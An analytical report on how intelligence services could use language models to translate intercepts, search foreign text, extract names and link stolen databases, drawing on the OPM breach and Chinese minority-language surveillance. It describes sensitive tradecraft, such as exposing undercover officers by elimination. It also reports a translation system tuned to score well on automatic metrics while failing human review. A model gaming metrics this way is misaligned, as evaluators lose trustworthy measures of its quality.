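This translation is good enough for sorting messages by subject. It mentions a relative, a crossing and a date, so it would be put in the same category as the original. But it would seriously mislead a patrol, which would wait in the first days of the month for a man who won't move until the middle of it, if he moves at all. The patrol might also wait for the wrong man, because Arabic has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while English "uncle" covers both. Even a translator who made no mistake could lose that detail.

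Tencent's figures give a rough estimate of the gap between translation good enough for sorting and translation good enough for detailed reading. The company ran its strongest new model, which has 30 billion parameters, on 5,000 texts from real use and had two other language models score the results out of 100. Only 2.2% of the translations scored below 60, a fair proxy for those that would leave a reader unsure what the text was about. But 31.8% contained at least one mistranslation. Many of those were probably minor, and the texts were not intercepts. Still, a service that can trust such a model to sort its archive should expect an error in about one message in three when it reads for detail.

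### How testers score a translation

The simplest automatic metrics compare the software's output with a human translation and count the short runs of letters they share. Under chrF, one of these metrics, "will cross" and "won't cross" would count as nearly the same sentence. Neural metrics such as COMET are small models trained to predict the score a human would give. The newest approach is to prompt a strong language model to list the errors and score the translation.

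Human evaluators also start by marking errors. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a bilingual reviewer highlights each mistake, labels it minor or major, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. In an older method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators also put each error in a category, and a formula subtracts points for each one, so the best possible score is zero.

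Machines now predict these marks fairly well. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) on a combined measure of agreement with human reviewers, where 1 is perfect. Language-model judges scored about 0.83, compared with 0.75 for chrF and 0.74 for COMET. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, dropped the older neural metrics for this reason in *North Small Translate* (2026) and used an OpenAI model as its judge.

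Human scores are not very reliable either. Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for a single translation typically differed by about 16 points. When they had to choose the better of two translations, they agreed with a panel of experts 54.7% of the time on average, while Tencent's automatic judge agreed 59.9% of the time. Small differences in score between leading systems therefore mean little, whether people or software do the scoring.

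### What human reviewers found in 2025

WMT runs the main annual machine translation contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which human reviewers marked the leading systems in 16 language pairs. The table gives the average marks for professional translators, the best of three closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4), Tencent's entry and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The numbers in brackets show where reviewers ranked Tencent's entry, with a range where they could not separate it from its neighbours.

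| From and into | Human translator | Best closed model | Tencent's entry | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini, 92.9 | 91.8 (2–3) | 89.0 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | Gemini, 90.7 | 87.2 (4–7) | 88.1 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | Claude, 86.9 | 88.2 (2–4) | 85.0 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | Gemini, 83.4 | 80.2 (2) | 73.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini, 90.3 | 88.4 (4–5) | 85.8 |
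| English to Czech | 84.5 | Gemini, 88.7 | 87.1 (2) | 85.1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini, 85.8 | 79.9 (8–12) | 79.3 |
| English to Italian | none | Gemini, 79.4 | 78.7 (1–4) | 71.7 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini, 94.2 | 92.2 (2–4) | 78.7 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | Gemini, 78.8 | 70.3 (5–6) | not marked |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini, 77.6 | 63.2 (5) | not marked |
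| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 3.2 (11–16) | 56.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri (India and Nepal) | 92.6 | Gemini, 94.9 | 1.7 (19) | 77.3 |
| English to Maasai (Kenya) | 9.6 | Gemini, 9.8 | 4.8 (6) | 3.0 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | Gemini, −4.4 | −6.1 (3–7) | −8.1 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | Gemini, −2.7 | −2.5 (1–3) | −3.8 |

The automatic ranking had put Tencent's entry first in all these pairs except Bhojpuri. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this is because Tencent had trained the system to score well on the same kinds of metrics. In Egyptian Arabic, the most extreme case, the entry ranked first automatically but then scored only 3.2 out of 100. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, and the metrics did not test for the variety of Arabic.

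In 2025 the closed models had a clear lead in smaller languages. Gemini was 14 points ahead of Tencent's entry in Icelandic and 18 ahead of DeepSeek in Bhojpuri. In large languages the closed models led the better of the two Chinese systems by only a few points, and they had no lead in English to Chinese, the pair a Chinese service would need to translate stolen American e-mails.

Most other services need translation into English, but 13 of the contest's 16 language pairs start from English and none ends in it. Writing good Icelandic is harder than understanding it, and the two worst failures, standard Arabic in place of Egyptian and Swahili in place of Maasai, would not arise if the software were translating those languages into English. The Maasai scores are probably worthless, since the human translator scored under 10 and the reviewers hardly agreed with one another. The gaps in the table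 therefore probably overstate what an English-reading agency would lose by using a domestic model.

One part of the contest did resemble interception, because entrants had to translate speech from YouTube clips, for which the organizers supplied automatic transcripts made with Whisper. Kocmi and colleagues break down the best system's scores by type of text for 14 language pairs, and speech scored lowest in ten of them. The best system translating into Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The organizers attribute the low speech scores to transcription errors, which would be more common in recordings worse than a YouTube clip.

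### Closed and open models in 2026

The organizers of the 2026 contest planned to have people evaluate every entry and to focus their tests of general language models on open-weight ones (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Developers have since published their own comparisons on the 2026 texts, using automatic judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked systems in 21 language pairs and placed OpenAI's GPT 5.5 consistently near the top and small open models, with 9 to 20 billion parameters, near the bottom.

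Size explains more of that result than openness does, because *Hy-MT3* finds the large open models level with the closed ones. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the average mark from two Chinese models acting as judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Alibaba Qwen model. The second is the mark from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Every model except Tencent's own wrote out its reasoning before translating, which Tencent estimates takes from several times to more than ten times as much computing.

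| Model | English and 31 major languages | English and 64 low-resource languages | WMT 2026 texts | Mandarin and five languages of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 95.2 / 91.8 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 89.5 / 81.7 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 95.1 / 93.2 | 95.1 / 90.8 | 89.2 / 81.3 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 94.6 / 92.3 | 94.1 / 89.4 | 87.1 / 79.2 | 86.9 / 69.8 |
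| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8 / 92.1 | 96.6 / 89.4 | 92.6 / 83.5 | 92.2 / 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95.8 / 92.5 | 94.8 / 89.4 | 89.5 / 83.0 | 90.9 / 68.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 96.2 / 92.1 | 95.9 / 89.5 | 91.3 / 83.5 | 84.9 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters (Google, open) | 94.9 / 91.7 | 90.5 / 85.8 | 84.1 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 55.3 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters (Tencent) | 94.8 / 91.4 | 92.7 / 87.2 | 85.6 / 81.1 | 83.9 / 70.2 |

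Under the Chinese judges, the best closed model scores 1.6 points below the best open one for major languages and 1.5 below for low-resource languages. Under OpenAI's judge, it scores 0.7 and 1.3 points above. Because the lead depends on the judge, these scores are weak evidence that either model translates better. Both sets of judges agree only on the WMT texts, where they score the Chinese open models higher, by 3.1 and 1.8 points.

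There are good reasons to discount these numbers. DeepSeek's model graded its own output. Tencent wrote the grading scheme and made one of the models it compares, and its entry in the 2025 contest did much better in automatic evaluation than in human evaluation. The first two columns use FLORES, a set of sentences that has been public since 2022, so any of the models may have seen it in training. Scores for low-resource languages are the least reliable. The WMT organizers would not use neural or language-model metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had shown that they work for those languages. According to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, the languages included in multilingual tests tend to make models look better on low-resource languages than they are.

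Even when heavily discounted, these results give little support for a large frontier advantage on ordinary written text. However, Gemma, a small downloaded model, keeps up only in major languages and falls well behind in the languages of China. Commercial translation services did even worse in low-resource languages. With the Chinese judges, Microsoft's scored 79.4 in the second column and Alibaba's Qwen-MT-Flash scored 72.4. An intelligence service that compared a stolen frontier model with the translation product it bought three years ago would see a big improvement, but it could get most of it by downloading a free model.

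A closed model still has a visible advantage on garbled input. Tencent ran photographed text in 23 languages through text-recognition software and gave the imperfect output to several models to translate. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.0, Hy-MT3 45.7 and GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open model, 42.8. The test did not include the strongest open models in the table above, so the true gap may be smaller. The gap matters because scanned documents and transcripts of bad phone lines are garbled in much the same way.

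### Uyghur, Tibetan and the languages next door

China has some 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, and its government wants to read what they write online. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traces a state programme to build language models for this purpose. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. On its website, the laboratory describes the goal as a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would find topics, follow their spread and measure sentiment in posts, pictures and video.

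The laboratory describes a single task of collecting online material from both China's minority regions and countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Kazakh has 13 million speakers in Kazakhstan, and more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence complained in a 2022 white paper that language barriers held back counterterrorism and intelligence analysis in neighbouring countries.

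Most of this evidence comes from websites, procurement notices and policy papers, which show what the institutions want and pay for but not how well the systems work. Ryan and colleagues describe the programme as in development and, in some cases, in testing. A month before their report, China announced a Tibetan language model that still had to be registered with the regulator, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025).

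Ryan and colleagues attributed the state's involvement to a market failure. They wrote in December 2025 that DeepSeek and most other commercial models could not handle these languages well enough for monitoring, and that companies had little reason to improve them. Eleven months later, in Tencent's test of translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese, DeepSeek's new model scored 92.2 with the Chinese judges, level with GPT-6.1 Sol at 92.1. With OpenAI's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.9 points higher than DeepSeek but only 1.6 higher than Hy-MT3. Tencent doesn't give scores by language, and Cantonese may be raising the average because it has plenty of written material.

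DeepSeek got that result only by reasoning before it translated. Without reasoning, its score dropped to 70.7, while Hy-MT3, which also translates without reasoning, scored 83.9. A Chinese agency sorting millions of Uyghur posts may therefore do best with a small specialist model from a Chinese company. Based on these scores, it has no reason to steal an American model for written Uyghur or Tibetan. Translating Uyghur phone calls is a separate problem that these tests did not cover.

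### Searching foreign text without translating it

The older way to search a foreign-language archive is to translate the search terms, which avoids translating the archive itself. Software translates "border crossing" into Arabic, adds synonyms and dialect spellings, and looks for those words. This takes little computing power, but it misses text that uses different words.

The newer way compares meanings. A multilingual embedding model converts a passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Its developers train it on translated pairs, so that a sentence and its translation get nearly the same vector whatever the language. The service runs the model over every message once and stores the results. When an analyst types a question in English, the same model converts it into a vector q, and the software ranks every message by how closely its vector d points in the same direction:

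similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and an Arabic message at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A message at (−0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0 and rank far lower. The software translates only the top hundred or so messages for the analyst to read. With about 1,000 four-byte numbers per vector, the vectors for a billion messages take up about 4 terabytes, far less than an archive of recorded calls.

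This method meets the sorting standard but not the other one. "Will cross" and "won't cross" usually get very similar vectors because they are about the same thing. It also handles rare names and code words badly, so a service would keep an ordinary word index alongside the vectors. The method works only for languages the embedding model has learned, which is presumably why Chinese institutions pay for their own models. Ryan and colleagues list state-funded projects at Minzu University on tracking topics between Tibetan and Chinese, and between Mongolian and Chinese.

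A stolen frontier model offers little here, because embedding models are small, many are free to download, and a chat model's weights would need further training to produce useful vectors. The frontier model could still help at the end by rereading the top hundred passages and reordering them.

### What a better translation would change

Suppose 1,000 messages in an archive of a million matter, and a domestic model translates 2.2% of them too badly for anyone to recognize the subject. The service loses 22 messages, and a stolen model with half the failure rate would save 11 of them. If the next step, ranking, misses a tenth of the messages that reach it, the service loses another 100 or so with either model. Ranking would therefore be the step to improve unless translation were much worse than this.

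A worse model might garble 30% of messages in some language, and 300 of the 1,000 would then be lost before anyone ranked them. Gemma's marks in the languages of China suggest that a service could have this problem simply because it downloaded the wrong model. It could usually fix the problem by downloading a better one. The exceptions would be languages that no open model translates decently, and there is no good evidence that frontier models do much better in those. Gemini came first in Maasai, for example, with a mark of 9.8.

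The stronger model is easier to justify once a message has been shortlisted and someone wants to act on it. The volume is then small, a wrong date can have serious consequences, and a few points of accuracy on a garbled transcript could matter. A good linguist with the original recording would do better than either model, but agencies are short of linguists in the languages where models are weakest. Without one, a service could have two unrelated open models translate the same message and compare the results. If one translation has "will" where the other has "won't", the service can pay an outside translator to listen to just that part of the recording.

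## Extracting names and matching people across stolen databases

A service can read a translated message, but it can't search a million of them for one man until software has put their contents in a table. This step is called entity extraction, and matching people across databases is called record linkage. Software did both jobs long before language models existed, so a stolen frontier model has to beat older programs that are cheap to run.

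### From an email to a table row

Suppose a service intercepts an invented email dated 3 May: "Karim, my cousin Abu Samir lands in Istanbul on the 14th. His new number is 555-0147. Sami from the port office will meet him, so don't ring the old phone." An extractor might turn it into this:

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Abu Samir | copied from the text |
| Relation | cousin of the sender | "my cousin" |
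| Destination | Istanbul | copied from the text |
| Arrival | 14 May | "the 14th", plus the month in the email's header |
| New phone | 555-0147 | copied, after working out whose number it is |
| Met by | Sami, port office | copied from the text |

Finding the names is easier than linking them to the right people and details. Someone has to attach the number to the cousin, not to Sami, and to know that "Abu Samir" means "father of Samir", a nickname that many men share and that does not appear in passport registers. The row also omits that the cousin has stopped using his old phone, which may be the most useful fact in the email.

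The traditional tool is a tagger, a small model that labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, a date or none of these. Developers train it on a few thousand hand-labelled sentences. A tagger can only label words already in the text, so it never makes up a name. But it can't turn "the 14th" into 14 May, and if the service later wants vehicle registrations too, someone has to label more sentences.

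A language model instead works from an instruction that lists the columns, and it writes the row itself, so it can handle a new column the same day. Because it writes the values, it may include something that isn't in the email, such as a surname for Sami. Software can catch many of these inventions by checking that each copied value appears in the email, and by making the model quote the words it used to work out a value like 14 May. These checks don't catch a real phone number that the model has attached to the wrong man.

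Testers score extractors by precision, the share of the returned values that are correct, and recall, the share of the values in the text that the extractor returned. Suppose a batch of emails contains 12 phone numbers and the extractor returns 10, of which 8 are right. Its precision P is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall R is 8/12, or 67%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 here is 73%. An extractor can't get a high F1 by returning everything, because the score stays close to the lower of precision and recall. But F1 treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so an extractor with 90% precision and 60% recall gets 72%, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The second is usually better for searching, because a wrong phone number tends to match nothing in any other database, while a missed one is lost. Wrong numbers matter much more if officers make arrests straight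 from the table.

The case for using a large model to extract simple fields is weak. Taggers with around 100 million parameters have found names in English news articles with an F1 above 90% since the late 2010s. A model with 30 billion parameters does roughly 300 times as much arithmetic per token. A tagger trained on edited news does worse on chat messages or bad transcripts, but a service can fix much of that by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A large open model labels 50,000 of the service's own messages, linguists correct a sample, and the service trains a tagger on the result, so the large model never has to read the whole archive. A frontier model would probably produce cleaner labels than an open one, though the linguists' corrections would remove part of the difference.

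A stronger model is more useful for links that the text only implies. If Karim writes a week later that "the doctor's brother got his visa", only someone who has followed the whole correspondence could tell whether the doctor is Sami. These cases are hard for taggers, but a service would have many of them only for people it was already watching.

### Deciding that two records are one person

Suppose a service holds 22 million personnel files and 80 million health-insurance records, with no identity number common to both. Comparing every file with every insurance record would mean 1.76 quadrillion pairs, so the software first narrows the list, a step engineers call blocking. If it compares only records with the same birth date, and there are about 30,000 possible dates, roughly 59 billion pairs remain. A simple program that scores a million pairs a second on each of 100 processor cores finishes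 in about ten minutes. A typing mistake in a birth date would keep the right pair from being compared, so the service runs the program again with another key, such as surname and postcode.

The standard way to score the pairs comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's statistics bureau, who published it in 1969. For each field, the method needs two probabilities. One, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and mistype. The other, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people. The field then adds a weight to the pair's score:

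weight if the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the weights look like this:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.00005 | +14.2 | −5.1 |
| Surname (1 person in 500 has it) | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
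| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| City | 0.70 | 0.01 | +6.1 | −1.7 |

Two records for a James Taylor have the same birth date but different cities. The pair scores 14.2 points for the birth date, 8.9 for the surname, 6.5 for the first name and −1.7 for the city, a total of 27.9. If 5 million people appear in both databases, only one possible pair in 350 million is a true match, and a pair needs 28.4 points to reach even odds. This pair is half a point short, so the chance that both records describe the same man is about 42%. The chance would be above 99% if the cities also matched, or if they differed but only one person in 100,000 had his surname, because a match on a surname that rare is worth 16.5 points.

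The service then sets two thresholds. The software accepts pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and passes the rest to a person. The method assumes that the fields vary independently, but they often don't. For example, twins share a birth date, a surname and usually a city. Officials in some countries enter 1 January for people who don't know their birthday, so agreement on that date is worth far less than 14 points. A statistician can adjust for both problems.

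### Language models as matchers

A language model can replace the person who checks the doubtful pairs. The operator gives it two records and asks whether they describe the same person. Its answer may draw on information that the formula lacks, such as the fact that Peggy is short for Margaret.

Peeters, Steiner and Bizer tested this approach in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023). Until then, most of the best matching systems had used small language models such as BERT, which need many labelled pairs for each new task. They argue that large models with no training for the task often do better than the small ones, and handle unfamiliar records better. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's small GPT-mini still worked well on other datasets, but Meta's open Llama models generalized less well than before. Speech recognizers fine-tuned on rural Palestinian clips likewise generalized less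 well to Lebanese ones.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) found that small models could perform nearly as well as large ones after fine-tuning, at a much lower cost. An intelligence service has unusually good training data for this when two stolen databases share an identity number. It can hide the number, train the model to match the records on everything else, and then use the model on databases that have no number in common.

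How the operator asks the model to match records also affects accuracy. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) tested three ways of asking on eight datasets. The simplest was to ask about each pair separately. Showing the model two candidates and asking which was the better match raised F1 by 10.7% on average, and letting it choose from a whole list of candidates raised F1 by another 5.32%. In the paper's own system, a medium-sized model narrowed the list before a stronger one chose from it. This system improved on the single methods by 2 to 18% and cost less.

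These gains come from the design of the process, so a service can get them with a domestic model. The evidence is indirect, though, because the benchmarks cover shop products, academic papers and films rather than people. A language model is good at recognising the same camera when two shops describe it in different words, but it can't separate two men called James Taylor with the same birthday without another field. The models in these studies are also a few years old, and both open and closed models have improved since.

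### What the intruders took from OPM

The thefts from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) are the best-documented case of stolen data that a foreign service could link with other sets. In the summer of 2015, OPM announced that intruders had copied the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. In a separate theft, they had copied the Social Security numbers and other details of 21.5 million people from databases of background investigations for access to secrets or positions of trust. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. According to OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015), 3.6 million people were in both sets, for a total of 22.1 million.

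| Part of the trove | People | Form | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records: names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses, job assignments | 4.2 million | table | an ordinary database |
| Background-investigation forms | 19.7 million applicants, plus 1.8 million others | mostly fixed fields, with some written explanations | an ordinary database, and a reader for the explanations |
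| Investigators' interview findings | some of the 21.5 million | free text | a reader, human or machine |
| Fingerprints | 5.6 million | images or measurements | fingerprint-matching software |
| Usernames and passwords for the online form | no published count | table | an ordinary database |

The contents of the forms depended on the job. The form for low-risk posts runs to eight pages and the form for security clearances to 127, according to *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The longer form asks for ten years of home addresses, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use, and psychological treatment. Christensen adds that OPM's files may also contain summaries of interviews with neighbours and co-workers, tax returns and polygraph results. OPM has not published a full list of what the intruders took, but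 it has confirmed that some stolen records included interview findings. It has also said that it has no evidence that the thieves reached its separate health, payroll and retirement records.

OPM itself took months to work out the size of the loss. It first counted 1.1 million stolen sets of fingerprints, and its *Cybersecurity Resource Center* now puts the number at 5.6 million. In September 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told senators that the agencies did not know specifically whose records the thieves had.

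US officials privately blamed the Chinese government. Clapper had publicly called China the "leading suspect" that June, and Beijing had replied that such speculation was neither "responsible nor scientific", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. A year later, Republican investigators in the House of Representatives linked the two rounds of hacking to the groups Axiom and Deep Panda based on their malware and methods, Federal News Network reported.

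### Which exposures the OPM files can explain

The main public account of how China used the files is *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies*, a Los Angeles Times report of 31 August 2015 (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015). According to the report, US intelligence officials had seen evidence of China's Ministry of State Security combining the OPM clearance files with medical data and airline passenger records. Hackers took the medical data from the health insurer Anthem in January 2015, in a breach that involved 80 million people. The passenger records were taken from United Airlines that May. Two officials told the reporters that the cross-indexing had exposed at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover officers. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, answered "Absolutely" when asked whether foreign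 services had used such data against US operatives.

Zach Dorfman described earlier exposures of undercover CIA officers in a December 2020 Foreign Policy article, *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. Three former US officials told him that around 2013 Chinese intelligence began identifying the officers as they arrived in African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they had cleared passport control. CIA officials believed the likely explanation was stolen travel, health and personnel data, but they had no "smoking gun".

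The dates don't fit the OPM breach well. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the intruders copied the background investigation files in July and August 2014. FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015) says the copying began on 3 July. The exposures from about 2013 therefore came before both the theft and its disclosure.

| Date | Event | Account |
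|---|---|---|
| By about 2010 | Chinese services build databases of flights and passenger lists | Foreign Policy |
| July 2012 | Earliest known intrusion into OPM's network | House Oversight Committee |
| Around 2013 | Chinese operatives identify CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe | Foreign Policy |
| July–August 2014 | Intruders copy OPM's background investigation files | House Oversight Committee |
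| December 2014 | Intruders copy the personnel records | House Oversight Committee |
| January 2015 | Hackers take Anthem's data | Bennett and Hennigan |
| About 26 March 2015 | Intruders copy the fingerprints | House Oversight Committee |
| May 2015 | Hackers take United's passenger records | Bennett and Hennigan |
| June–July 2015 | OPM discloses both thefts | House Oversight Committee |

Hackers may have stolen some personnel data earlier, from OPM or from a contractor. One former counterintelligence executive told Dorfman that US intelligence knew of an OPM hack in 2012, although the House investigators found that OPM first learned of a breach in March 2014. Krebs on Security (2016), a cybersecurity news site, reported the investigators' complaint that OPM's weak security left it unclear exactly how and when the attackers got in. According to Nextgov's *Timeline* (2015), hackers were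 also active from April 2013 in the network of USIS, a contractor that carried out background investigations.

Travel data is a simpler explanation for the first cases. Foreign Policy reports that Chinese intelligence had hacked biometric data from Bangkok's international airport, but doesn't say when. It also reports that two former CIA officials knew of China's flight-tracking program by about 2010. A fingerprint or photograph could expose an officer who had flown through Bangkok under one name and arrived in Africa under another, without any personnel file. Between 2010 and 2012, China also used a flaw in the CIA's secret communication system to find and kill or imprison dozens of CIA agents. The agents' messages may have led China to some of the officers who ran them, though Dorfman's sources don't claim this.

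The 2015 account fits the dates better, but it also has gaps. Bennett told PBS News Hour that officials had evidence that China was using the information, and then said "we don't know exactly how they are using it". The details are classified, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia, China ‘aggressively’ identifying U.S. operatives* (2015). *Did China and Russia Really Need Our Help Targeting Spook Techies* (2015), a post on the national-security blog emptywheel, pointed to another possible leak. A contractor named Reidy had reported that someone hacked a CIA reporting system at least as early as 2007. If he was right, foreign services may have found the engineers without the OPM data.

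Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the damage would be great. In *The OPM Hack*, written before OPM confirmed the larger theft, he argued that the United States could limit its losses because it knew what China had. Clapper's admission in September weakens that argument. Knake also thought the threat of blackmail was overstated, since he knew of only one case since the Second World War in which it had led a government employee to hand over secrets. Anyone who had admitted drug use on the form and still received a clearance, he argued, had nothing left to hide from their employer. His best argument was that if commentators could work out within a week how to find CIA officers from OPM's files, the agency's counterintelligence staff should have dealt with the problem long before.

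### Finding spies by elimination

The method that worried Knake's readers looks for missing names. CIA records were never in OPM's databases, according to New York Times reporting in NWA Online's *U.S. officials worry hacked data exposes spies posted in China*, and this at first reassured officials. But many CIA officers work in embassies under diplomatic cover, and a real diplomat would normally have an OPM file. Chinese intelligence could list everyone China had granted a visa to work at a US diplomatic post and look for those who had no file.

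The CIA withdrew a number of officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution, current and former officials told the Washington Post in September 2015 (the article is available from HeraldNet as *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*). CNN (2015) reported that officials also thought NSA and Defense Intelligence Agency staff in China were at risk. This shows that the people best placed to judge the danger thought China could run the comparison, but not that it did.

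A single database command can make the comparison and return every name on one list that has no match on the other. If 1,000 Americans hold such visas, and the software compares each with only the OPM records that have the same birth date, it makes about a million comparisons, which takes a laptop seconds.

Its weak point is record linkage. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are undercover officers without an OPM file and 900 are diplomats. If the matching misses the files of 10% of the diplomats, because of a married name or a mistyped birth date, the list of suspects has 190 names and just over half are undercover officers. If it misses only 2%, the list has 118 names and 85% are undercover officers. One clerk could check even the longer list by hand in about two working days, at five minutes a name, so no language model is needed.

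The CIA could have defeated the method by arranging for its officers to have OPM files, the kind of precaution Knake assumed. The withdrawals suggest that some officers lacked that protection, or that the agency wasn't sure it would work.

Simple comparisons have exposed other cover stories too. US officials concluded that Russian intelligence had identified CIA staff at the Moscow embassy because their payroll payments differed from those of real diplomats, according to Foreign Policy. Some officials thought that China had passed Russia the clue from the OPM files. Matching OPM's files to Anthem's would have been even easier, because both contained Social Security numbers, which software can match exactly. Passenger records usually have no such number, so matching them requires the kind of scoring used for James Taylor's records.

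### What a language model would add

Everything that officials described in 2015 happened before large language models were in use. Bennett and Hennigan mentioned only "sophisticated software", and Ars Technica's *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies* (2015) added that Chinese and Russian services had used private software companies and criminal hackers to obtain and analyse the data. A former senior NSA official told Dorfman that between 2010 and 2012 Chinese agencies went from only stealing large datasets to also sifting them quickly, and that China was placing intelligence facilities near language and data processing centres.

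An analyst who spent five minutes reading the free-text narrative in each of the 19.7 million applicant files would need about 820 working years. A service in 2015 would therefore have read only the narratives of people it had already picked out. A language model can read every narrative, at a computing cost that a state could probably afford.

The clearance form already asks applicants to list the foreign countries they have visited and the people they know there, so a database query can find everyone with a contact in Shanghai. The narratives add details that the form has no fields for. An applicant might explain that he lost touch with a roommate after she joined a ministry, or a neighbour might tell the investigator that the applicant has started drinking since his divorce. A model could turn these remarks into database rows, as it did with the email about Abu Samir.

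At this scale, even a low error rate would produce many false cases. The rates in this example are invented, and nobody has published real ones for files like these. Suppose 20,000 of the 19.7 million files mention a relative or friend who works for the Chinese government. A domestic model that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other files would return 18,000 real cases and about 197,000 false ones. A frontier model that finds 95% and wrongly flags 0.3% would return 19,000 real cases and 59,000 false ones. The service could also have the domestic model reread the 215,000 files it flagged, using a stricter question. If that removed 90% of the false cases and 10% of the real ones, about 16,200 real cases and 20,000 false ones would be left. That list would have far fewer false cases than the frontier model's single pass, but also about 2,800 fewer real ones.

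Foreign contacts are hard to identify because an American form spells a Chinese name in Latin letters without tones, so "Li Na" could stand for several combinations of characters and a very large number of women. A Chinese service would want to know which woman it is, because she knows someone with a US clearance. A language model could propose the likely characters and extract the city, the employer and the year they met from the applicant's explanation. Ordinary linkage software could then score the candidates against China's own population records, and an analyst could query the joined tables in plain language. Chinese open models are trained on many Chinese names, so an American frontier model would add little. An American service would have the same spelling problem with Arabic or Russian files, but lists of known variants such as Mohamed and Muhammad solve much of it.

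A frontier model would probably help most in judging a person's record as a whole. Officials told Dorfman that the OPM data, paired with travel records, could reveal odd patterns of behaviour, or biographical details and career steps that mark someone as a likely spy. For example, a supposed agricultural attaché might have studied Farsi, have a two-year gap in his addresses, and always fly home through the same airport. No single field would show that he is a spy, and a better model may well detect more. But the service would do this only for a few hundred people whom the list comparison had already singled out, and good analysts could read that many files themselves. The model would save them time and perhaps catch a few cases they had missed.

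Another limit is that any language model would summarize a false career as readily as a true one. The victim of a theft may have planted false records in the data, or begun creating misleading ones after discovering the theft. Victims have the opposite worry, that intruders changed their records. After the OPM breach, a source in US intelligence quoted by Krebs on Security wondered whether the intruders had altered records as well as copying them, for instance to clear people whom a foreign service had recruited in advance. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of that.

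### How the files age

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called the OPM data a treasure trove that would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off", according to the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence. Clapper told the senators it was a gift that would "keep on giving for years". They were right about some of the data, but other parts go out of date much sooner.

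Elimination is the first method to fail as the stolen files age, because it relies on genuine diplomats being in them, and anyone hired since 2015 isn't. If 8% of an embassy's diplomats leave government service each year, only 40% of today's diplomats would have been in government service eleven years ago. Of the 900 genuine diplomats in the earlier example, about 540 would now be missing from the files along with the 100 undercover officers, so a person without a file would have a 16% chance of being a spy. China could restrict the test to people old enough to have joined before the theft, but that list gets shorter every year. Home addresses, job assignments and passwords also become outdated quickly.

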